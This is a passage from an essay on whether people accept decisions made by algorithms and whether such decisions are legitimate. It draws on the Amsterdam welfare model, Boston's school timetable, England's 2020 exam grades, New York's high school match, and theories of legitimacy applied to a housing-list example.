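The lead disappears in the only study in the table whose participants received a real result. Newman and colleagues also found a much smaller gap among university employees who expected changes to their own personnel procedures than among people reading about an imaginary company. Perhaps people who only read a story rely on their general opinion of machines, while people who receive a result judge mostly by that result.

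However, assigning course topics also differs from deciding bail in that the stakes are tiny and nobody has to judge a student's character. The study by Chen and colleagues is the best test of stakes here, because it used the same design for decisions ranging from a camera refund to a prison sentence. The human lead was about 0.35 points for the refund, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for the sentence. It grew with the stakes, but chance could easily have produced differences of that size.

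The kind of task has more support as an explanation. In the 2025 experiment, Esch and colleagues asked people to rate each task on a scale from entirely human to entirely mechanical, and those who thought a task more mechanical rated the AI better on every measure. But people disagreed about how mechanical the tasks were. Ratings for allocating kindergarten places averaged 44, where 100 was entirely mechanical, and were spread across much of the scale. Since participants chose these ratings themselves, people who liked AI may also have been readier to call a task mechanical. Allocating flats would probably divide people too, because it combines mechanical work, such as counting years on a waiting list, with judgements such as whether a damp room is worse than a violent neighbour.

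Whether the decider is labelled AI or human might also matter again when results are very bad. Esch and colleagues mention a study by Yalcin and others in which the effect of the decider depended on how favourable the result was, and they suggest testing results much worse than getting an unwanted topic. Eviction or a year without a home would be examples.

People judge an AI decider by comparing it with the human who would otherwise decide. They view software more favorably if they expect that human to be biased, and less favorably if they expect the human to notice what is special about their case. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach describe an experiment by Miller and Keiser in which Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture that suggested their town's police force had too few Black officers. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach also cite a study by Marcinkowski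 and colleagues in which students thought an algorithm would handle university admissions more fairly than a committee would.

Southern households could hold either view. A family that believes the housing office favours the north may welcome a ranking that no official can alter. A family whose file the office lost needs someone to listen, look for the file and correct the record, which software that ranks files as they stand won't do. The same family might hold the first view and change to the second when it learns that its file is missing.

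None of these experiments had a language model make the decision. Project Deal let models bargain for people, but it had no human agents to compare them with. Language models could also change what people expect from a machine. Chen and colleagues' participants had to imagine a computer that could follow John's argument, whereas a family can now put its case to a chatbot and get a relevant answer. That might make a hearing before software seem more worthwhile. It might also make losing harder to accept, if the family had begun to think the machine was on its side.

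## Public allocations by software that were accepted or withdrawn

People in the experiments on AI deciders could only rate a decision. When a government uses software to allocate something important, people can also petition, demonstrate or refuse to comply, and officials can withdraw the system. Officials in Amsterdam, Boston and England dropped their systems, while New York City has used software to assign high school places for two decades.

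Three of these four systems were withdrawn, but that doesn't mean most such systems fail, because reporters and regulators investigate failures more than systems that draw no complaints. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, an investigation of Amsterdam's system, acknowledges that earlier reporting, including its journalists' own, covered the worst cases. New York's match is just as unusual, since economists study it partly because it has lasted.

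### Welfare checks in Amsterdam

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker can refer the application to investigators, who may demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. Investigations can delay payments, and more than half find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model meant to take over the referrals. It learned from 3,400 past investigations and scored each application using 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets and any earlier benefits. Because the system allocated the burden of being investigated, the losers were honest applicants whom it flagged.

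Amsterdam followed nearly all the usual advice on responsible AI. It chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, left out gender and nationality, took outside advice and tested for bias. It measured fairness by the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. The first version wrongly flagged 17.7% of applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.7% of Dutch applicants, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

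The same model looks biased against Dutch applicants on another measure. Of the Dutch applicants it flagged, 39.6% did not need investigating, compared with 33.3% of the non-Dutch applicants it flagged. Both results are possible because the model flagged 53% of non-Dutch applicants and 35% of Dutch ones. When groups really differ in how often their applications need checking, correcting one kind of unfairness makes another worse.

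The developers then changed how much each past case counted in training, which closed most of the gap between nationalities but widened the one between full-time parents and other applicants. In 2023 they ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the corrected model. The table shows which group was more likely to be wrongly referred at each stage.

| | By nationality | By gender |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers, without the model | Dutch | Women |
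| First model | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Corrected model, in tests | Little difference | Men |
| Corrected model, on live applications | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

Accounts of the model's accuracy conflict. Lighthouse Reports found that it mostly increased the number of investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at choosing them. The city reported on openresearch.amsterdam that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false alarms, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Because privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, city staff ran the journalists' tests, and they could not fully reproduce some of their own earlier figures.

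In late 2021, early in the project, the city presented the plan to its Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups. After the council objected that treating age as a risk factor was discriminatory, the developers removed age and some other variables. The council's main advice, in March 2022, was to stop the project, but the city went ahead. The council had argued that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights, and that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

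Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023, 20 months after that advice, because the city could not rule out that the model discriminated. The Participation Council's objections may have made politicians more alert to bias, but the pilot's results changed the decision. City of Amsterdam's *Besluit van de raad van de gemeente Amsterdam tot intrekking* (2024) records that the city council later abolished the Participation Council, on a proposal the mayor and aldermen made on 12 December 2023. Nothing in the decision connects the abolition to Smart Check. Under City of Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet* (2025), clients or their representatives hold at least six of up to twelve seats on a new advisory council.

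Ending the Smart Check pilot did not make welfare checks equal. Referrals went back to caseworkers, whose mistakes had affected women and Dutch nationals more. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a decision to go back to the analog process". The case provides little evidence about acceptance, because nobody has published a survey of the applicants who were screened in the pilot.

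### School start times in Boston

Boston's public schools start at different times so that one bus can serve several of them. In 2017, about 30% of black students and 10% of white students started before 8 a.m., which most parents disliked, according to Route Fifty's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses* (2019). The district held a contest for software to plan bus routes and start times, and a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology won.

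The team's timetable would have been more equal by the district's measure. The law professor Ellen Goodman reports in The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019) that about 54% of students in each major racial group would have started between 8 and 9 a.m., compared with 39% of white students, the best-served group, under the existing timetable. The share of secondary students starting after 8 a.m. would have risen from 27% to 94%.

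Much of the burden would have fallen on younger children. The new timetable would have changed the hours of 84% of schools, and 17 schools, mostly for younger children, would have opened at least two hours earlier. The Henderson, which teaches children with serious medical needs alongside others, would have started at 7:15 instead of 8:30, although the district had promised exceptions for schools with many medically fragile children. WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017) describes a three-year-old pupil there who gets her breakfast slowly overnight through a feeding tube and whose family needs almost two hours to leave the house. The district offered families after-school programmes, letters to employers and transfers, but no way to have one school's times recalculated.

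The Boston branch of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) also opposed the plan. In Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Proposed Bell Times*, it objected that more than two-thirds of black and Latino elementary pupils would start before 8 or after 9. This is consistent with the district's 54%, which also counts the high school students who gained. The branch also argued that spreading a change equally is not equitable when parents of colour more often have low-paid jobs with inflexible hours. A parent who can't leave work at 2 p.m. may have to pay for childcare that a richer parent could afford.

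The School Committee approved the new policy on 6 December 2017, and the district published the timetable the next day. Within about a week, an online petition against it had more than 8,000 signatures and about 200 opponents had gone to a committee meeting. The superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the timetable on 22 December. In a letter printed in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, he conceded that it had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended".

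The district kept the team's other product, its bus-routing software, which eliminated 50 buses and saved $5 million a year without lengthening rides or walks to the stop. Parents therefore did not reject every decision made with an algorithm, and those who saw no change at home had little reason to ask how the district planned its routes.

Many high school students and their parents welcomed the plan online, and nobody counted supporters and opponents, so the protests don't show what most families wanted. Goodman thinks people might have accepted more of the plan if they had been able to explore the model and see the trade-offs, but that those who lost out would probably have objected however officials explained it.

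### Exam grades in England

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's exams because of the coronavirus. Students were to receive the grades they would most likely have achieved (Ofqual, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, 2020). Ofqual, which regulates exams in England, asked teachers to propose a grade for every student and to rank the students in each subject. A formula then set how many of each grade a school would get, mainly from its results in previous years and its current students' earlier exam results. Students received those grades in rank order. If the formula allowed two A grades in a class of 20, the student ranked third got a B at most, whatever the teacher had proposed.

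Ofqual had consulted the public in April and received more than 12,000 responses. But students did not see how the formula affected their own grades until 13 August, when they got their results for A-levels, the exams that decide most university places. The formula had lowered about 39% of the grades that teachers had proposed. Even the best student a weak school had ever taught could receive a grade that reflected earlier students' results.

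Private schools appeared to do best. Their share of A-levels graded A or A* rose by 4.7 percentage points from the previous year, from 43.9% to 48.6%. The share rose by 2 points in comprehensives, 1.7 in academies and 1.2 in grammar schools, all of which are state schools (Tes (2020)). One reason was that the formula relied on teachers' proposed grades for very small classes, which are more common in private schools. Another was that private schools started with far more top grades, so a similar proportional rise added more percentage points. Their share rose by about 11%, and the share in comprehensives, which had been roughly a fifth, rose by almost the same proportion.

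Comparing the final grades with the centre assessment grades (CAGs) that teachers proposed shows a different pattern. At A and A*, the formula lowered grades more for students in richer areas than for those in poorer ones, while at lower grades it did the reverse, according to Ofqual's *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020). Nobody can tell which students the formula wronged, because no one sat the exams.

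After students demonstrated, the government and Ofqual gave way on 17 August and awarded each student the higher of the teacher's grade and the formula's. About 38% of A-level grades were then A or A*, compared with about 28% under the formula and 25% in 2019. So the grades that students rejected were, overall, slightly better than the previous year's. Outcome favourability depends on what people compare their result with, and these students compared theirs with the grades their teachers thought they deserved.

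Teachers' grades also had problems. *Exams 2020* (Whittaker, 2020) reports that Ofqual later found 6,300 entries for GCSEs, the exams taken at about 16, that may have received disproportionately high grades, and that most of these entries were from private schools. Ofqual found no evidence that the year's awards had systematically disadvantaged poorer pupils.

Regulators in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland also had to abandon their methods, which were broadly similar to Ofqual's according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, so the details of Ofqual's consultation are unlikely to explain the revolt. The Royal Statistical Society's Sharon Witherspoon, quoted in AOL's *Statistical models used to award exam results to be reviewed* (2020), blamed a lack of transparency. The statistics regulator also worried that public bodies would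 avoid such models for fear of a backlash. If they do, they will not build some systems that people would have accepted.

### High school places in New York

Until 2003, families in New York City listed up to five high school programmes, and each school made its own offers. Some students got several offers and many got none. Each year about 30,000 ended up at a school they hadn't listed. The economists Atila Abdulkadiroğlu, Parag Pathak and Alvin Roth helped the city replace this system with a single match, and that number fell to about 3,000 in the first year.

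Under the new rules, families could list up to 12 programmes in order of preference. The software first sends each student to their first choice. Each programme provisionally keeps the students it ranks highest, up to its number of places, and rejects the rest, who go to their next choice. A programme can drop a student it has kept if a higher-ranked one applies later. When no rejected student has a choice left to try, the provisional places become final.

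Under the new system, putting a popular programme first doesn't reduce a student's chance at the second choice. Under the old system, some schools favoured students who had put them first, so families had to guess which school they could safely put first. Families still need some caution because the length of the list is limited, and a student who lists only popular programmes may get none of them.

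Families control their lists but not how programmes rank applicants. Some programmes choose by grades, while others use a lottery and may give priority to certain groups. The eight specialised high schools admit students by a separate exam. In 2019, Stuyvesant, the most selective of the eight, offered seven of its 895 places to black students.

The match reduced inequality in how students were assigned. In 2017 Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Nikhil Agarwal estimated that the students who gained most were those the old system would probably have sent to a school they hadn't chosen. The match did much less to reduce differences in which schools families ask for. Researchers at New York University reported in 2013 that low-achieving students got their first choice about as often as others, but the schools they put first were weaker on average. A family that gets its first choice has little reason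 to complain, even if it listed a weak school because it didn't know of a better one it could reach.

Disputes over admissions continue, mostly about the parts families don't control. In 2018 Mayor Bill de Blasio proposed replacing the specialised schools' exam. Asian American students held most of the places at those schools, and many Asian American parents organised against the proposal. The state legislature did not pass it. In 2020 he announced an end to the priority that some high schools gave to students from their own district. Parents also pressed the city to reveal the lottery numbers it had given their children.

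Twenty years of use is weak evidence that people think the system is fair, because a family that wants a place at an ordinary public high school has to enter the match. The alternatives are a charter school, a private school or a move out of the city. Few parents would want the old system back, but that only shows that the match is better than what it replaced.

### Consultation before anyone knows their own result

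In Boston and England, officials consulted people about general aims, months before software had produced any results. Parents could easily support later starts for teenagers when they didn't know that their own five-year-old would have to start at 7:15. Boston held 17 community meetings and received more than 10,000 survey responses, and the MIT team made adjustments based on this feedback. But officials had no effective way to show families how the changes would affect their own mornings. Parents could see their own results only at the meetings held after the timetable came out, and Boston withdrew the plan after those meetings.

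The survey may also have made people angrier. Most respondents wanted school to start between 8 and 8:30, which the district could not give everyone without paying for many more buses. *BPS Parent*, a parent's article in the Dorchester Reporter, quotes one parent who told the School Committee, "you can’t ask us what we want, then do what you want". This resembles the frustration effect that Robert Folger described, though nobody can check whether Boston's parents would have been calmer without a survey.

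In Amsterdam, the consultation influenced which variables the model used but not whether the city would use it. The council's members had wanted to discuss whether to use the model at all, and they stopped taking part after six months. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought that the council would never have supported it. If he was right, the city was asking for advice on a decision that it had, in practice, already made. Such a consultation may still be worthwhile, since removing age from the model was an improvement, but officials should not expect it to produce agreement.

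New York families give their preferences every year, and those preferences directly affect where their own children go to school. This may help explain why the school match has lasted. It may also have lasted because it was clearly better than the old system, and one city's experience can't separate the two explanations.

Goodman suggests that Boston should have shown people a draft of the model and revised it with them. A city could do the same with its flats by publishing a trial ranking and allowing several months for corrections. A southern household might then discover that its file was missing before anyone else had moved in. But people who stand to lose can use the same months to preserve the existing arrangement. Goodman notes that a Boston timetable that changed less would also have been less equal.

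### Losers who could organise

England's students forced a change in four days and Boston's parents in about two weeks. Amsterdam's council of welfare recipients asked the city to stop, but the city continued for 20 months. The simplest explanation is that the groups differed in political power. According to The Regulatory Review's essay, the MIT team thought most of the critics at the School Committee came from wealthier parts of Boston. Welfare applicants are poor, depend on the office they would be criticising and deal with it individually, so anyone the model wrongly flagged would have had trouble finding others in the same position.

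Wealth can't be the whole explanation, because civil rights groups speaking for poorer families also opposed the Boston plan, and students of all backgrounds protested across England. Those who lost out in both places had other advantages too. They learned their results at the same time, could make one simple demand, and could point to something they had expected to keep, such as an 8:30 start or a teacher's grade. In New York, unsuccessful applicants never held the places they miss out on, and those places go to many different students at many different schools. One of the city's strongest campaigns came from parents defending a system in which their children already did well.

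People who would gain from a change are often less vocal than those who would lose. Boston's teachers' union warned that the reversal would be hard on families who had welcomed later high school starts, and on schools whose days still ended after 4 p.m. They lost the benefits of the new timetable before receiving them, and the district went back to the old one, including its inequalities. Officials who treat silence as acceptance and protest as proof of unfairness will tend to favour groups that can bring many people to a meeting.

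Some allocations are also easier to reverse than others. England's regulators could raise a student's grade without lowering anyone else's, although universities then had to find room for more students. Boston could cancel a timetable that had not started. A city that has already let its 40 flats cannot give one to another applicant without removing a tenant.

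## Whether acceptance amounts to legitimacy

Even if most of the losing households were content, the city would still have to show that it was entitled to give the north 28 flats and the south 12. To get from a fair process to a rightful list, a defender of the city needs four premises:

1. The process met the right standards.
2. The people affected accept the result, or could not reasonably reject it.
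3. A process of this kind gives its results authority, so people ought to go along with them even when they disagree.
4. The inequality that remains does not cancel that authority.

Experiments on procedural fairness mostly test whether people accept results, and acceptance is only half of one premise in the argument for legitimacy. The rest of the argument depends on moral reasoning and on facts about how the city made its list.

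### Cakes, trials and bets

People who disagree about who deserves a flat can often agree that a ranking should use accurate files, treat like cases alike and allow corrections. Anyone can check whether a city kept such rules, which is the best reason to start with the process. How much keeping them proves depends on the kind of procedure.

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) distinguishes three kinds of procedural justice. In perfect procedural justice, people have a standard for the right result and a procedure that is sure to reach it. If equal slices of cake are fair, whoever cuts the cake should take the last slice, because they then get the most by cutting equally. Rawls thinks such cases are rare.

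A criminal trial is an example of imperfect procedural justice. The right result is to convict defendants if and only if they committed the crime, but no set of rules always achieves this. A court may follow the law carefully and still convict an innocent person.

In pure procedural justice, there is no separate standard for the right result, so whatever a fair procedure produces is fair. Rawls gives the example of gambling. If people freely make bets that favour neither side, and nobody cheats, the final distribution of money is fair, however unequal.

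A fair procedure justifies a result only if somebody actually carries it out. Almost any division of money could have come from a series of fair bets, so a result isn't justified just because a fair procedure might have led to it. A city that ranked households by score therefore can't defend the 28 and 12 by pointing out that a lottery could have produced the same list.

The procedure must also start from fair conditions. For shares of income and wealth, Rawls requires a just constitution, just economic and social institutions, and positions open to everyone on fair terms. Even then, he wants any resulting distribution to count as just only "so long as it is within a certain range".

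A housing list is much more like a trial than a series of bets. If the city wants to house the families in greatest need, a careful ranking makes the right list likely but can't guarantee it. A southern family whose file went missing has suffered something like a wrongful conviction, even if every official followed the rules.

Rawls also treats cases like the flats separately. He uses the term allocative justice for dividing a fixed stock of goods among particular people with known needs, who neither produced the goods nor have earlier claims on them. In such cases he thinks it natural to share the goods according to wants and needs. His argument for leaving results to a fair procedure concerns a society's whole system of rules, which affects what people produce as well as who gets it.

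A defender of the city can reply that people rely on housing lists. If a family waited six years because the city promised flats to those who waited longest, the rule gave them a claim, and Rawls thinks justice involves honouring such claims. But then the list's results can be judged by whether they honour those claims, as a trial's verdict can be judged by whether it is correct.

If the condition about background institutions is taken strictly, no lottery or market anywhere could make its results fair, because no city has fully just institutions. A more workable version would require only that no known injustice affects the allocation in question. Under this version, the southern office's lost files clearly count against the allocation. So would a registration form that only people with a good internet connection could complete, since even a perfect lottery among the 100 households on the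 list would not help families that never got onto it.

### Who could reasonably reject the list

People who live with a result often know things about it that officials don't, which is a good reason to give weight to their acceptance. But if a list were legitimate only when everyone accepted it, each of the 100 households would have a veto. If a majority were enough, the 40 winners and 11 losers who accepted the result could make any list legitimate.

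Acceptance is stronger evidence of legitimacy when people have an alternative. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun 2005), a review of research on procedural fairness, describes court programmes in which litigants first went to arbitration and could then refuse the award and insist on a trial. Data from federal courts in nine American states showed that accepting an award was more strongly linked to thinking the hearing fair (0.47 on a standardised scale) than to the size of the award (0.20). Litigants who accepted gave up the option of a trial, but a family that accepts its place on the housing list usually has no such alternative.

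Many philosophers therefore ask what people could reasonably accept. In Rawls's later work, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, political power is legitimate when officials use it under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable and rational citizens can endorse. According to its abstract on PhilArchive, a 2000 paper by Cynthia Stark argues that such hypothetical consent can't create political obligations but can create legitimacy. If that also holds for housing, a losing family might have to concede that the city may run the list, even though the family never promised to obey it.

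Stone and Mittelstadt doubt that this method can settle the details of automated decisions. Reasonable people who agree on equal political rights may still disagree about how to weigh a damp room against four years of waiting. Whatever weight the city chooses, some reasonable household could reject it. They allow exceptions for systems that have become part of a society's basic institutions and for groups with much in common, such as members of one profession, but applicants for public housing are not such a group.

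One reply is that people need to agree only on how to choose the weights. Households that disagree about how much damp and waiting time should count might all accept that an elected council should decide by vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar procedural reading of Rawls, in which a decision can be justified because it was made democratically, even if it is not fully just. Other philosophers think people can support the same decision for different reasons. One household might favour ranking by waiting time because it is simple, and another because nobody can exaggerate how long they have waited.

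Rawls offers a further test, in which people choose principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, abilities or place in society, so that nobody can design principles to suit themselves. He meant it for the basic principles of a society, but a household could also apply it to the housing list. Someone who didn't know whether they lived in the north or the south would probably not choose to be ranked from files when one office had lost half of its files. By this test, southern households could reasonably reject the list even if they all said in a survey that they were satisfied with it.

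### Liking a procedure that changed nothing

MacCoun calls procedural fairness a "double-edged sword", because the wish to be heard and respected helps people cooperate but also leaves them open to manipulation. He gives an example from a judge's settlement conference in an American injury case. The lawyers had worked out a settlement, but the plaintiff wanted a proper hearing, and her lawyer feared that she would refuse the settlement for that reason. So the judge put on a robe and let her testify from the witness chair, with nobody else in the courtroom to listen. After testifying, she agreed to the settlement.

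An insurance executive once asked MacCoun and a colleague how to make meetings between clients and claims adjusters more formal, so that fewer clients would contest their claims. The sociologist Erving Goffman had described something similar in 1952, when he wrote that confidence tricksters "cool the mark out" by helping the victim accept the loss and go home quietly. *Let Them Eat Due Process*, an essay by the psychologist Craig Haney, makes a political version of the complaint, arguing that the American preoccupation with due process distracts from large and lasting inequalities.

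The students in Lind's experiment thought a procedure fairer when they could comment on a decision that was already final, and the researchers warned that people would be easier to mislead if the decider hid that it was final. *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice* (Hildreth, Moore and Blader, 2014) states in its title that having voice "makes people think they will get what they want". Orderly rules do not make censorship rightful, but *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) cites research in China in which orderly legal form, without guaranteed rights or independent courts, raised the perceived legitimacy of policies as controversial as online censorship.

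Researchers who call people deceived may be putting their own values in place of other people's. MacCoun reports that before a decision, people prefer the procedure most likely to give them what they want, and afterwards they judge it by how they were treated. They may change their view to console themselves, or because experience has taught them what they care about.

MacCoun suggests that researchers can compare what people believe about a procedure with how it works, without judging whether the outcome is just. The city could ask losing households whether their statements affected the ranking, then count the statements that changed a score. If 40 of the 60 said yes but no statement had changed a score, those 40 households' satisfaction would be based on a false belief.

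Esaiasson and colleagues cite MacCoun's warning as an extreme version of the common belief that procedures strongly affect acceptance. They dispute that belief because their own experiments found only small effects. If they are right, a dishonest city could not gain much acceptance from a sham hearing. But a sham hearing is easy to hold, especially when software conducts it, so even a small effect might tempt the city. MacCoun also notes that fair treatment mattered less to people who identified strongly with an ethnic minority and weakly with the wider society. A city would thus have the least success manipulating these people, who also trust it least.

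Another reply is that people's perceptions are evidence of how officials treated them. Tyler and Meares (2014) write that people take their treatment by legal authorities as information about how those authorities regard them and their group. People can often judge that treatment well. A woman knows whether the housing officer interrupted her, had read her file or answered her question. If southern households report more contempt than northern ones, the city should treat their reports as evidence of how its officials behaved.

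The philosopher Seth Lazar goes further in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), arguing that social relations depend partly on how participants understand them. People who can't tell whether others are treating them as equals don't have equal relations with them, but mistakenly believing that one is being slighted isn't enough to make a relationship unequal.

This reply works better for complaints than for praise. A city might fake respect to win acceptance, but it wouldn't fake contempt for that purpose. A family's feeling that it was respected is therefore weaker evidence of how it was treated than another family's report that an official ignored it. Neither shows what the software did with the family's file.

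### Where authority could come from

An authority can give people a reason to comply whether or not they think its decision is right. A household in 41st place may believe it needs a flat more than the household in 40th, and still have no right to move in. The question is how a procedure could create such a reason.

A fair procedure alone seems insufficient for legitimacy. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund asks why a society shouldn't settle its laws by tossing a coin. A coin gives each side an equal chance and nobody can bribe it, yet few people would think a law chosen this way had the authority of one passed after debate and a vote. Estlund concludes that a procedure's authority also depends on its tendency to reach good decisions. It must do better than chance, and people with any reasonable outlook must be able to accept that it does. If it meets both conditions,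 its decisions can bind people even when they are wrong.

Estlund's argument depends on some decisions being better than others, whatever procedure produces them. If two families have equal claims to the last flat, a coin toss is as good as any other procedure. But if one family has a child with asthma living in a damp room, a coin toss ignores a fact the city ought to consider.

Thomas Christiano gives equality a larger role in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008). He argues that people disagree about justice, have fallible judgement, and tend to favour their own interests without noticing it. If one group imposed its view of a just distribution, everyone else could see that it was giving their judgement less weight, even if its view was correct. An equal say in common decisions treats people as equals in a way everyone can recognise, whatever they think of the result. Someone who defies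 a democratic decision puts their own judgement above everyone else's. But a majority that takes away a minority's vote or basic liberties destroys the equality that gave its decisions authority.

Estlund and Christiano were writing about laws, so their arguments apply most directly to the council's choice of criteria. Under Christiano's argument, the council has a strong claim to decide that need should count for more than waiting time, but a software firm whose engineers quietly chose the weights does not.

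Joseph Raz offers a more practical test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks an authority is normally legitimate if people act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. Its directives then replace some of those reasons instead of being added to them. Raz calls this the "service conception" of authority.

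A losing household has a relevant reason not to take a home from a family that needs it more. It can't see the other 99 files, but the housing office can, so following an accurate list helps the household act on that reason. The lost southern files weaken this case for following the list. A northern household can still rely on the list to compare itself with its neighbours, but a southern family that follows it may give way to someone who needs the home less. By Raz's test, the list might therefore have authority over one family and not another.

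Critics object that knowing best doesn't give anyone the right to decide for others. Stone and Mittelstadt imagine someone who would manage a friend's money much better than the friend does, but who still has no right to take it over. They separate the questions of who may hold power, how it is used, and for what ends, and say that writers on automated decisions keep answering the last two when asked the first. For example, the apartheid state in South Africa could be justified in enforcing its laws against murder because they prevented killings, but this did not make the regime legitimate. Raz replies that the objection shows only that knowing best isn't enough, not that it is irrelevant.

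Stone and Mittelstadt assume that powers a legitimate government has already granted need no further justification, so an office doesn't need a new mandate every time it buys software. It does need one when the software changes who decides or what they can do, for instance when a supplier sets the policy. They consider consent, public reason and democratic authorisation as ways to provide it. They think consent is unsuitable for important goods, because people with little money have the fewest alternatives and so would be the most likely to live under illegitimate systems. They find that public reason leaves too many details open. They are most hopeful about democratic authorisation, which gives people equal influence over how the system works, though they don't claim that this would make its results fair.

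Lazar also asks about the ends of power, its use and who holds it, but he calls proper use "legitimacy" and the right to hold power "authority", whereas Stone and Mittelstadt use "legitimacy" for the right itself. His main addition is a publicity requirement, under which people must be able to find out whether officials are using power properly and with the right to do so. He imagines a town that picks 100 litter constables with a secret random system and keeps no record. A constable who orders a stranger to pick up rubbish can't prove the appointment, and Lazar doubts that the order gives the stranger any reason to obey.

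Lazar thinks officials owe explanations mainly to the public and only partly to the person who lost. A household that the software correctly ranked 70th may have no complaint of its own, yet residents can still object if nobody authorised the software. The explanation must let a reasonably competent citizen judge the system as a whole. As *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) summarises it, those in charge must reveal the decision rules and show that the training data are suitable evidence, that the process is robust, and that it can make the right decisions for the right reasons. Telling each household its score would not meet these requirements.

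Legal scholar Gilad Abiri starts from what the public believes. Abiri argues that alignment, meaning that an AI system safely pursues the right objectives, does not settle legitimacy, because people may reject even a benevolent system if they don't recognise anyone's right to run it. He recommends three principles:

- Integration: institutions that people already regard as authoritative, such as legislatures and regulators, should make the rules.
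- Familiarity: officials should publish the rules and reasons in forms that people know how to use.
- Contestation: people should be able to get an impartial second look that can change the result.

Abiri warns that organisations can fake all this, which he calls "legitimacy-washing". His example of a more serious attempt is Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about posts. He thinks such procedures can improve how a company moderates speech but can't justify its having so much power over speech.

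Abiri's recommendations would help a housing office, but his definition of legitimacy creates a problem. If legitimacy consists of public recognition, a convincing sham appeal achieves it as surely as a real one does, at least until people find out. Abiri insists that appeals must be real, partly because people eventually see through fake ones, but that is no reason to object to a fake that nobody will detect. The objection has to rest on something other than public belief, such as Lazar's claim that people are entitled to know how others use power over them.

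### When inequality undermines the procedure

Legitimacy would be useless if any remaining inequality ruled it out. People will always disagree about whether a distribution is just, and with 40 flats, 60 of the 100 households must go without. This argument is the best defence of the last premise, and it is supported by Rawls's view that legitimate institutions can be unjust.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard Arneson and Steven Wall think the legitimacy of institutions depends on how closely they approach an ideal egalitarian distribution. On their view, a less democratic procedure would be legitimate if it produced more equality overall. The usual reply is that this treats political equality as less important than other kinds of equality. The city would also need someone to decide what the ideal distribution was, and residents disagree about that.

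A more modest objection is that inequality can undermine the conditions that made the procedure fair. If 56% of northern applicants and 24% of southern ones got a flat every year, a southern household would have about a 25% chance of still being without one after five years (0.76⁵), and a northern household less than 2%. This calculation treats each year as an independent draw, which a ranking isn't, but it shows how a gap that looks tolerable in one year can build up. Families who keep losing may also move away or stop applying, which leaves them with less influence over the next set of criteria.

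Rawls thinks people should judge whether the whole arrangement is just, not whether each transaction is just in isolation. This helps the city when the south does badly in one year, but weakens its case when the south does badly every year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Tommie Shelby's point that institutions often lack legitimacy from the standpoint of oppressed minorities, who rightly see that the social order is unjust. If the southern households are in that position, their rejection of the list may show better judgement than the north's contentment with it.

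### A lottery for the flats

Imagine that the city drops its ranking and draws 40 of the 100 names at random. Each household has a 40% chance, and the north should get about 20 flats. The exact chance that it gets k flats is the number of ways to choose k of the 50 northern households and 40 − k of the 50 southern ones, divided by the number of ways to choose any 40 of the 100:

P(k) = C(50, k) × C(50, 40 − k) ÷ C(100, 40)

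| Flats for the north | Chance in a fair lottery |
|---|---|
| 15 or fewer | 3.3% |
| 16 to 24 | 93.4% |
| 25 to 27 | 3.2% |
| 28 or more | 0.1% |

The last figure is 0.00101, or about one in a thousand. A gap this large in favour of either region would occur about once in 500 draws.

If an honest lottery gave the north 28 flats, the result would be as fair as any other, provided the households had equal claims. Residents would still be right to suspect cheating. Suppose one city in a hundred rigs its draw so that the north always gets at least 28. Among 100,000 cities, the 1,000 that cheat would all report such a result, and so would about 100 of the 99,000 honest ones. A city that reported one would therefore be about ten times as likely to have cheated as to have run an honest draw. A public draw with a record that anyone could check would remove most of this doubt and meet Lazar's publicity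 requirement.

The lottery is weak because the households' claims probably aren't equal. A family of five in one room could reasonably reject a procedure that gave a couple with a spare bedroom the same chance. Respondents in the Swiss siting survey also disliked lotteries, and Estlund's argument suggests their objection was reasonable. Drawing lots has most authority among households whose claims the city has good reason to treat as equal.

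### A ranking that has to justify its criteria

An honest lottery would almost never produce 28 and 12, so the city can't attribute its scored result to luck. Something connected with region affected the list, and the city has to say what it was. This doesn't prove that the ranking is biased against the south. If needy families are concentrated in the north, a ranking by need should give most of the flats to the north.

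The defence depends on facts that residents can check. If 30 northern and 14 southern households are overcrowded by the city's own definition, a split of 28 and 12 places is close to what an accurate ranking would give. If 25 households in each region are overcrowded, overcrowding can't explain the gap, and the city must point to another criterion or admit a mistake. The missing files matter most here. The city could restore them and rerun the ranking. If the north's share fell from 28 to 22, the city's errors would account for six of its original places.

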